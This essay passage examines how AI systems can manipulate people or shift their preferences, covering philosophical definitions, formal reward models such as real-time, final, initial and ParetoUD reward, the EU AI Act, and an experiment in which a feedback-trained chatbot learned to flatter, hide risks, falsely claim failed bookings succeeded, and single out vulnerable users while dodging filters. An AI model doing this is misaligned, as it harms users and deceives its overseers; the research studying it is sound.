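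*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, the adviser could tell the student that it is bringing up the reservoir now because he is feeling low. The adviser would then be hiding nothing, but a student in that state might still agree.

The nurse's case raises a different difficulty, because nobody can say everything. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and a surgeon who says both must still choose which to say first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear about survival. Noggle argues that a deliberate choice of wording can be manipulative even when some wording is unavoidable, which some people deny. He gives the example of a man on a crowded train to a job interview, who is bound to bump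 into other passengers but isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the adviser can't excuse its choice of six facts by saying that it had to leave something out.

### Four marks and a comparison

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but they don't settle on one definition. An AI has an *incentive* to change people if changing them would increase its reward in training. For instance, a system that recommends posts might get more clicks if its users became more predictable. An AI has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has anything like a human mind.

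A system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could in principle produce a manipulative message by chance, without any incentive. Defining manipulation as intentional would exclude such accidents, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

Deciding what counts as harm requires a judgement about values. If a news recommender shifts its users' politics to the left or right, somebody has to decide whether this is bad for them. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn, even though it has to influence them to be useful.

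In the five conversations, the adviser always has an incentive and always plans, so only covertness and harm can distinguish them. The accounts then give roughly these verdicts:

| Resident | Avoids conscious reasoning | Uses non-rational means | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (true fact) | no | no | no | no | no | neither |
| Shopkeeper (vivid, honest appeal) | no | yes | no | no | no | neither |
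| Nurse (selected truths) | no | no | yes | no | yes | covert, perhaps harmful |
| Student (low mood) | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | covert, perhaps harmful |
| Farmer (requested therapy) | partly | yes | no | no | no | neither |

Some entries depend on details. If the photographs left the shopkeeper far more frightened than the odds justified, he would count as having been tricked. If the farmer didn't understand what the exercises were for, the influence on him would be partly hidden.

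Testing for trickery and testing for hidden influence lead to the same verdicts here, and most people would probably agree with them. But the two tests can lead to different verdicts. If the adviser admits that it is taking advantage of the student's mood, it isn't hiding its influence, but it may still be giving him an exaggerated sense of danger. It could also secretly arrange for the nurse to come across a fair summary of both sides, which would hide its influence without giving her a distorted picture.

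The last column doesn't settle the student's case, because the reservoir might turn out to be good for him. Noggle discusses a similar problem, in which Irving manipulates Tonya so that she won't go back to an abusive partner. This seems justified overall, but helping her without manipulation still seems like it would have been better. If so, a penalty that counted only harmful manipulation would miss what is bad about Irving's method, and a ban on all manipulation would sometimes forbid the right thing.

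Perhaps no definition of manipulation fits every case. Felicia Ackerman argues that none of the usual features, such as deception, pressure or the inhibition of rational thought, is either necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation in varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. A council could still penalise manipulation by deducting more points for closer resemblance. But it would have to decide how much each feature counts, and the adviser would look for tactics that this scoring penalised too lightly.

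In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays from 2023, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. An AI could therefore do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. She thinks legitimacy depends on how the change happens, and especially on whether people remain able to determine and correct their own course.

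This gives a good reason to treat the farmer and the student differently, since the farmer chose his goal and can stop the exercises. It also explains why an AI shouldn't just try to keep everyone's values as they are. But almost any serious commitment makes some later changes of mind less likely. To say which of these effects matter, we need some idea of what a healthy capacity for changing one's mind looks like.

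### Byrnes's doubts about the distinction

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation may not be precise enough to build into an AI. He works on AI whose motivation would loosely resemble the kinder side of human motivation, combining a desire for people to feel good with a desire to follow norms and respect people's preferences.

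Byrnes fears that the first part would eventually win. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure might gradually shift society's norms until people accepted a future devoted to nothing else, while following the current norms at every step. A precise definition of manipulation could prevent this. Byrnes is looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that holds up even when a very capable AI searches for loopholes.

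Byrnes's argument begins with how we think about wanting. When you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict each movement of her hand, but you can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, so you say that she wants it. Byrnes thinks we intuitively treat such a want as having no cause. We think of our own choices this way too, and finding a cause makes them feel less free. Someone who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach made him want food may feel a little like its puppet.

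On this view, you have been manipulated if your action traces back to somebody else's free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we say that the button went down because of what Bob wanted, and that you were his instrument. We assign blame the same way, which is why someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery.

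But wants do have causes. Bob's desires came from his biology and circumstances, just as yours did, and tracing the causes back never leads to an uncaused will in either of you. Byrnes concludes that the intuitive idea of manipulation relies on a picture of free will that doesn't match the world.

Byrnes adds that the words also express approval or blame, since we tend to call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. People who become skilled at changing what others want usually describe their own work in flattering terms, and he gives the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People* as an example.

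A concept with confused origins could still correspond to something real, as many everyday ideas about physics do. Byrnes therefore reviews the replacements researchers have proposed, including comparisons with what a person would have wanted had the AI done nothing, and finds that none solves his problem. A recurring difficulty is that even a plain true fact can change what someone wants, as it did for the teacher. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none useful for aligning AI.

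He also doubts that an AI would keep our intuitive concept of manipulation as it became more capable. The better it could predict people, the more they would look like any other system that responds to outside influences. Engineers can calculate lunar trajectories despite the false intuition that the moon follows us at night, because they use proper physics for the calculation. But an AI that used its proper model of people would no longer be using the model that contains the idea of manipulation. Or it might keep the idea and, as people do, call whatever it was doing helpful counsel.

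Several commenters thought Byrnes relied too heavily on free will. One described deception without mentioning free will. An AI tells a person something false or incomplete, and she predictably forms wrong beliefs and then acts in a way that serves the AI's preferences instead of her own. Byrnes replied that not every example has to mention free will, and that he had discussed it mainly to make readers take seriously the possibility that no True Name exists.

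This makes his conclusion less dependent on his claims about psychology. An account of manipulation as trickery, for instance, doesn't require an uncaused will. But someone applying that account has to know which emotions suit a situation and which facts matter for a choice, just as someone applying the test of harm has to know what is good for people. An AI could learn to make these judgements fairly well, but the definitions would then be only as reliable as its grasp of human values. Byrnes wanted a definition of manipulation partly to protect people if that grasp failed.

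Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. He suggested asking whether people would trust the process by which they change their minds. His starting point is a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says roughly that you should defer now to the opinion you expect to hold later:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

If you learned that a month of reading would leave you 80% sure that the town needs a reservoir, you should be 80% sure now. But you shouldn't defer to opinions you will form while drunk, or after someone has made you doubt your own sanity. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if you should defer to the new opinion in advance, and illegitimate otherwise. He extends this to wants, noting that many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

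This explains why the student's late-night enthusiasm shouldn't count for much, since he wouldn't have deferred to it that morning. But Demski presents the idea as convenient terminology, and expects the criteria for a legitimate change to be as complicated as human values.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth gives a reason to think that a True Name exists even though nobody has found it. He supposes that a general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to some part of itself. A part working on one of these could often do better by taking over another part and making it work on the same problem. If this happened all the time, the mind couldn't carry out any complicated plan. So a powerful mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do it. He admits that we can't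 tell from his argument what that way is.

Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Suppose you want to look nice tonight and your wool sweater is wet. While working out how to dry it, you might consider a very hot dryer, but you would reject the idea because you still have the evening in mind and the heat would shrink the sweater. No part of you has to refrain from manipulating another, because looking nice is the only thing you ultimately care about here.

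Wentworth replied that the danger is that you focus so much on the drying problem that you neglect everything else, and that people often get lost in a subgoal this way. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said that people later notice they have missed their real goal, feel bad about it and learn to do better.

Another commenter defended Wentworth with a different example. People who need to buy food will happily set a reminder, which influences their future selves, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they'll be hungrier later and buy more. This suggests that we draw some line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of steering ourselves, even if our minds work on one thing at a time.

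Even if Wentworth is right, a solution for the parts of one mind might not work between an AI and a person. When one part takes over another, we can call this a failure because it spoils the larger plan that both parts serve. A person deciding what to want has no such plan against which to judge the influence. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that only wants paperclips would protect itself from manipulation simply because losing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want and care about how that happens.

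Byrnes concludes that an AI should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop any plan that would bother the supervisor. He regards this as the obvious default. But it raises his original worry again, because the AI could also influence what bothers the supervisor.

### Why later approval is no test

If philosophers can't agree on a definition, we could ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible check on recommender systems. It fits the case of the farmer, who would presumably be glad to think about drought less.

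But the influence itself can produce the approval. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed. Suppose only 70% of residents are later glad they received honest advice, because some would have preferred not to know about the mains. If brainwashing makes all of them glad, it scores higher than honesty on a test of later approval. People can also resent legitimate influence, such as an accurate diagnosis they didn't want to hear.

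Byrnes therefore thinks people should judge an influence in advance. Few would agree beforehand to brainwashing, while many agree to therapy. But one commenter pointed out that a fair number of people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated. They had agreed because they expected to find the changes beneficial, but they had not agreed to whatever the coach or therapist might do.

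People also cannot agree in advance to hear a particular fact, because they would have to learn it first. The teacher could agree to hear any relevant facts about water, but the adviser would then have to decide which facts were relevant.

An AI could greatly change people's values in small steps, even if we required their approval both before and after each change. Suppose a resident's values lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and she approves of any change of up to 5 points from her current position. Starting at 0, she would reject a move to 100. But twenty 5-point changes would take her there, and she would approve of each one before and after it happened.

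Two of Byrnes's commenters disagreed about whether this would be so bad. One argued that if an honest AI that answers every question about its methods persuades you to want a future full of pink ponies, then you probably do like ponies. The other replied that the AI might steer you away from asking the question that would make you shut it down. He added that he could recognize this process as manipulation from the outside, even if he would never call it that while it was happening.

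### What European law forbids

Legislators have had to draw a line even though philosophers disagree about where it belongs. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which appeared while the law was still a draft, connects "purposefully" with intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. This would separate systems that manipulate someone by chance from those that do it systematically to bring about some outcome.

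A system that uses such a technique breaks the rule only if it also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, all of these conditions must be met, so a breach depends on both the technique and the outcome.

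According to the Act's preamble, the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that meets standards such as the patient's explicit consent. That would protect the farmer's exercises if they were part of such treatment. The student's case is less certain. The adviser exploited his mood, but a lawyer would still have to show that the student would otherwise have decided differently and that his decision was likely to cause significant harm.

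The same difficulty arises with the town whose adviser hid the cheaper option and played on people's fears. Honest advice would probably have led to a reservoir too, and overpaying for water may not legally count as significant harm.

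## Whose preferences should score the outcome if the AI can change them?

The town's council could stop trying to define which kinds of influence count as manipulation and let the residents judge the adviser by their own preferences. But talking to the adviser may change what a resident wants, so the council would have to decide whether to count her preferences from before or after the conversation.

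In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a woman named Alice, whose health problems lead her to tell her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could follow either instruction, but if its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health. She then goes on eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who asked for help might have been horrified by this outcome.

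### A model with changeable preferences

Engineers often describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one fixed function, R(s, a, s′), gives the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind to this model and call the result a *dynamic reward MDP*. They write θ (the Greek letter theta) for everything in her mind that affects how she rates what the AI does, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probabilities

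P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

and each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). Each of these functions rates every step, including steps that the person goes through in a different state of mind. Today's Alice can therefore have a view about what the assistant should do when a later Alice asks for fast food.

A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total of R_θ over a *horizon* of H steps. If one policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach, the designers can use it. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases *normatively ambiguous*. In those cases, the designers need a utility function on histories that specifies whose ratings count at each step.

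This choice remains even if θ becomes one more part of the state and a single reward function covers the enlarged state. Somebody still has to decide how that function rates a step that the earlier and later Alice disagree about. The choice also remains if the state records the history, as in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any utility function on histories, recording the history can give an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies, but somebody has to choose the utility function first.

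### Three news items

An invented example shows how much the score depends on whose preferences are used. A news app shows a reader three items in a row. At first, she rates each ordinary news item at 10 and each conspiracy item at −10. The first conspiracy item she reads changes her preferences, so that she now rates ordinary news at 0 and every conspiracy item, including that first one, at 25.

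| Preferences that count | Three ordinary items | Three conspiracy items |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −10 + 25 + 25 = 40 |
| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 |
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 |

Ordinary news doesn't change her preferences, so it scores 30 under all three rules. The app will turn her into a conspiracy theorist if it maximises her satisfaction at the time or at the end, but will show her the news if it maximises the satisfaction of her initial preferences.

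### The preferences people have at the time

Carroll and colleagues use the name *real-time reward* for a score that rates each step by the person's state of mind at that step:

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment seems reasonable, because that is the person who experiences it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning do something similar, since people click on what appeals to them at the time. But these systems could also get more reward by making their users easier to please.

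Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI with a long enough horizon will always do this. Their theorem concerns a finite model with two reward functions and no randomness. The person starts with the original function, acquires the new one only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular reachable state, and can never change back. Let r_new be the long-run average real-time reward per step that some policy earns after the change. Let r_old be the highest long-run average that any policy earns without ever changing her. If

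r_new − r_old > ε

for some positive ε, then for every sufficiently large H, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her preferences.

In the news example, r_new is 25 and r_old is 10. Over n items, conspiracy theories score −10 + 25(n − 1) and ordinary news scores 10n, so conspiracy theories score higher once the app has at least three items to show. Making the change more unpleasant only raises the number of items needed. If the reader rated her first conspiracy item at −1,000, conspiracy theories would still score higher from 69 items onward.

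Real-time reward can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts her in a state of mind in which she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and inaction returns her to her original state. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, inaction scores 15, but influencing her twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI influences her because this raises her ratings of both options.

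Higher marks may show that someone is better off, but only if she uses the same scale before and after the change. Doubling all of the reader's original ratings wouldn't change the preferences they represent, but ordinary news would then score 60 and conspiracy theories −20 + 25 + 25 = 30, which reverses the result.

The reader also can't protect herself by exaggerating how much she dislikes conspiracy theories, because the converted reader could exaggerate how much she likes them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and expect each side to keep raising its numbers without end.

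### The preferences people end up with

Under *final reward*, the person's last state of mind rates every step:

Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The main argument for this rule is that people often see things more clearly in hindsight. But the rule is a test of later approval, and brainwashing would pass that test. The rule also gives the adviser even more reason to change the residents' minds than real-time reward does, because objections they have dropped no longer count.

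Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at 10. Once converted, he rates them at 100 and inaction at −100. With real-time reward, converting him scores higher than doing nothing only if the AI has at least three steps. With final reward, one step is enough, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100.

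Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward. Raters read the whole answer before judging it, so the chatbot can gain from anything that wins them over as they read, such as flattery or an authoritative tone. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because it treats every word a rater reads as something that might change her preferences.

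### The preferences people start with

*Initial reward* replaces θ_H with θ_0, so it rates every step by the person's initial state of mind. This protects the reader in the news example. It might also seem to remove any reason to change the person's preferences, since her later ones don't count.

But optimising for people's initial preferences can also prevent them from changing for the better. Suppose Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns to satisfy his initial preferences, even if he would soon have questioned them. Or suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he drifts back to his earlier views, convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for new ratings from time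 to time may not help, because he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

An AI can also change people's preferences as a by-product of satisfying their initial ones. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike the life and rate it −10 per step. An AI that maximises his initial preferences makes him a poet and endlessly encourages him to remain one.

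The effects can be stranger when preferences change with practice. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot helps a human player who comes to enjoy whatever job he does. At first he likes only delivering soups. If the robot maximises his initial preferences, it may stop him from putting an onion in a pot, in case he comes to like handling onions, even when the onion would improve their score. If it maximises real-time reward, it may block his access to plates until he gives in and handles onions. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy.

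### The preferences people would have had anyway

The designers could also try to discount the AI's influence. They would estimate how the person's preferences would have developed under the *null policy*, in which the AI does nothing, and use those preferences to rate what the AI actually does. At each step, the score averages the ratings of the different states of mind she might have been in by then, weighted by their probabilities:

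Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | null policy) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Carroll and colleagues call this *natural shifts reward*. Unlike initial reward, it allows for people growing up or changing their minds on their own. But it doesn't count improvements that only the AI could bring about, and it still makes Derek a poet, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

A stricter version uses real-time reward but permits only policies under which the person's state of mind develops with exactly the same probabilities as under the null policy. Carroll and colleagues count any difference in those probabilities as influence, even an accidental one, so this version rules out influence by definition. In most of their examples, it also rules out every policy except doing nothing.

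The designers could instead make the AI *myopic*, so that it considers only the next step. A myopic news app would never convert the reader, because her first conspiracy item scores −10 and an ordinary one scores 10. But it could still show her clickbait, which gets a click now and makes her trust the app less later. A longer horizon would let the app account for the lost trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let the app learn to make users addicted.

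Designers may not know whether their system is myopic. Some recommenders choose one video at a time, but pick the one they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results will eventually give it the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

### Giving every state of mind a veto

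Another option, *privileged reward*, is to pick one state of mind and score every outcome by the preferences the person has in it. The designers might choose the preferences they think she would have if she were calm and fully informed. This works if they choose well, but the rule includes no method for choosing.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between states of mind. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if its expected total is at least as high as that of the null policy according to every state of mind the person could reach:

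EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(null policy) for every θ.

The AI picks a Pareto efficient policy from these policies, which means that no other policy in the group would be better according to one state of mind without being worse according to another. The whole rule is called *ParetoUD*. It doesn't require a common scale, because it compares totals only within each state of mind.

ParetoUD does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided would be the worst result, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take up either career. The rule doesn't rank one career above the other, which leaves the AI to decide what kind of person Taylor becomes.

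In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, though, every action is one that the person would object to in some state of mind. The veto extends to any state of mind that some policy could produce, so preferences that only brainwashing would create can also block a plan. They suggest that if no useful action passes the test, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The table shows what an AI would do under seven of the rules in four of the paper's examples. It leaves out privileged reward because the results depend on which state of mind is chosen. In the last column, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has more energy.

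| Rule | Converts Bob | Pushes Derek to be a poet | Shows clickbait | Nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | yes | no | only as the last item | yes |
| Final | yes | yes, until the last step | no | yes |
| Initial | no | yes | yes | no |
| Natural shifts | no | yes | yes | no |
| Real-time, no influence allowed | no | no | no | no |
| Myopic | no | yes | yes | no |
| ParetoUD | no | no | no | no |

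These results assume a horizon of at least three steps for real-time reward in Bob's and Diana's cases, and at most two items in the clickbait case. The two rules that never lead the AI to do anything objectionable to Bob, Derek or the clickbait user also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and offer the examples as proof that each rule can fail. The examples don't show how often each rule would fail with real people.

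### The same numbers as music lessons

Now suppose the app offers music lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and the alternative is three of the user's favourite videos. She rates each video at 10. She expects to hate the lessons and rates each one at −10. After one lesson she finds that she loves playing. From then on she rates every lesson at 25, including the first, and videos at 0.

The music lessons score 40 by the user's preferences at the time, 75 by her final preferences and −30 by her initial ones. The conspiracy theories had the same scores, but most people would welcome the change the lessons bring. An AI that maximizes initial reward would not give her the lessons, just as it would not have turned the news reader into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximizes real-time reward or final reward would do both. ParetoUD rules out both changes, because each scores −30 by the initial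 preferences, while the alternative scores 30.

Any formula that uses only these numbers would treat the two users alike, which is wrong if the app should change the music student's preferences and leave the news reader's alone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's and Diana's cases are identical in their model. Before the change, Bob rates inaction at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100, and Diana gives the same ratings to being left alone and being nudged. After the change, both rate the first option at −100 and the second at 100. The actions also affect their states of mind in the same way. A single utility function on histories of the model therefore can't represent the view of someone who sides with both the original Bob and the energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

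The model leaves out facts that would distinguish the two cases, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and that the music lessons deceive nobody. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant, particularly as ratings from people. Even if designers could, someone would still have to decide which of the extra facts make a change acceptable, and that again requires deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate.

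It would also be useful to consider people's preferences about their own preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes a man named Giang who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. The music student might similarly wish that she enjoyed practising, whereas the news reader might dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can express such wishes only indirectly, by rating what the AI does, so they suggest letting people rate changes of mind explicitly. This would distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones in many cases, though an AI that can change people's preferences might also change which preferences they want to have.

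### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew studies how people should decide when their values may change, whether or not anyone is influencing them. He struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He disliked the idea of having less time for friends, but he had watched some of them come to value time with their children more. He didn't know whether to decide by the values he had or by those he would probably acquire.

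Some of his examples closely resemble the news app's choice. In one, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, but she would probably come to value conformity more on the job, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

Using final preferences is also a problem when a person would regret either choice. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and she will find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, by which the book would have been good, and wish she had written it.

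Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of selves who have to decide together. If u_i(o) is the utility of outcome o according to self i, and w_i is the weight of that self, then the utility for the group is

u(o) = Σ w_i u_i(o)

where the weights add up to 1. The person multiplies these group utilities by the probabilities that she now gives to the outcomes, and chooses the option with the highest expected total.

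Suppose the news reader's original self has weight w and the converted self has weight 1 − w. The original self gives ordinary news a total of 30 and conspiracy theories −30, while the converted self gives them 0 and 75. Ordinary news therefore scores 30w and conspiracy theories score 75 − 105w, so ordinary news scores higher if w is above about 0.56. The music lessons have the same threshold, but they score higher than the alternative only if w is below it. To show the reader the news and give the student her lessons, an app therefore needs a higher w for the reader than for the student.

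In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory gives people little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights they give their different selves add up to 1. She discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Under the theory, whether he should sign depends on how much weight he gives his present self relative to his retired self.

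Pettigrew foresaw this and devoted the second part of his book to which weights are reasonable. He argues for giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to one's present self, for example because they share more of its memories and values. Fernando should therefore sign. Past selves also deserve some weight if we now benefit, in a morally just way, from their sacrifices.

Burri answers with the example of Fernanda, whose preferences change in the opposite direction. She wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. Giving more weight to her present self would commit her to the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to defer to her more generous future self. The theory is compatible with a rule that gives morally better preferences more weight. But then it can accommodate either decision, and the choice depends on judging which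 preferences are better. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any other work in decision theory can do much better.

Her objection is more serious for an AI. Closeness to the present self favours the original preferences of both the news reader and the music student, so it can't justify treating them differently. The designers would have to decide that music is good to come to love and that conspiracy theories are not, and set the weights accordingly.

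An AI can also affect which selves exist to be weighed. If only selves who come to exist count, showing the reader ordinary news scores 30, because the converted self never exists. The news then has the higher score whenever w is above about 0.43. But the app's choice determines whether the converted self will exist, and so whether her preferences will count.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward, but they find it unclear how to separate Bob's utilities from the weights he gives to his future selves, because his original ratings already include how he feels about becoming a happy conspiracy theorist. They also worry that people who reassess the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

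The news app shows how this could happen. Suppose it always gives the reader's present self a weight of 0.7 and her other self 0.3. At the start, ordinary news scores 21 and conspiracy theories score 1.5, so the app plans to show her ordinary news. Then a friend sends her a conspiracy item, which takes the place of the first item and converts her. Her present self is now the converted one, and for the remaining two items, ordinary news scores 6 and conspiracy theories score 29, so the app switches to conspiracy theories. If it had kept the original weights, it would have continued to show her ordinary news, but under the same rule the music student would have kept getting videos after her first lesson.

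## Have AI systems learned to manipulate when scored on how people feel afterwards?

In theory, a rule that scores outcomes by people's final preferences rewards an AI for changing those preferences. Some researchers test for this incentive by training real AI systems on people's ratings and looking at what they learn. Others test capability by telling a system to change people's minds and measuring how well it does. Evidence of one isn't evidence of the other, because a very persuasive system might never have been rewarded for manipulating anyone, and a system whose training rewards manipulation might not be skilled enough to do it. There is much less evidence about whether anyone has been harmed.

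### Training on simulated users

Many chatbots let people rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained only to get good ratings. Another language model simulated the users and rated the chatbot.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests beforehand. After each round of conversations, the researchers picked out the ones with especially good or bad ratings. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that can learn from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Conversations lasted one or two turns, in four settings:

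| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

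The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

Only the advice setting closely resembles the problem of changing preferences. There, the user is undecided, the chatbot sways the decision, and the user later gives higher ratings because they enjoy the result. In the therapy and political settings, users already held the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorsed, and in the booking setting, they gave good ratings because they believed something false. Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic, so their experiment is better evidence that ratings can reward flattery and concealment than that they reward changing what people want.

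In a further test of the therapy setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first, vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. The vulnerable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

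A hypothetical example shows how a system can score highest by treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose 98 users each award one point for sound advice, while two vulnerable users each award one point for encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group what it likes earns 100. The gain over sound advice is small, but the score includes no penalty to offset it. Someone who checked conversations at random would find a harmful one only about once in fifty.

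Public tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to detect any change in the trained models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored the same as before training.

### Why the repairs disappointed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the added examples had worked.

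The researchers also had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This helped more, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had gone through. The chatbot instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never realize why it had brought up the weather, whereas they would eventually have found out that they had no ticket.

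In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, where the harmful behaviour was subtler, the filter often missed it.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. Quite often it also included a plan to deceive the user for the same supposed benefit. This looks like evidence of intent, one of the four marks of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues discuss, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

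The experiment involved no real users, so it can't show that the chatbot would have succeeded with people or harmed them. Williams and colleagues answer that their results matter if even a small minority of people would give ratings like these. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### Ratings from real users

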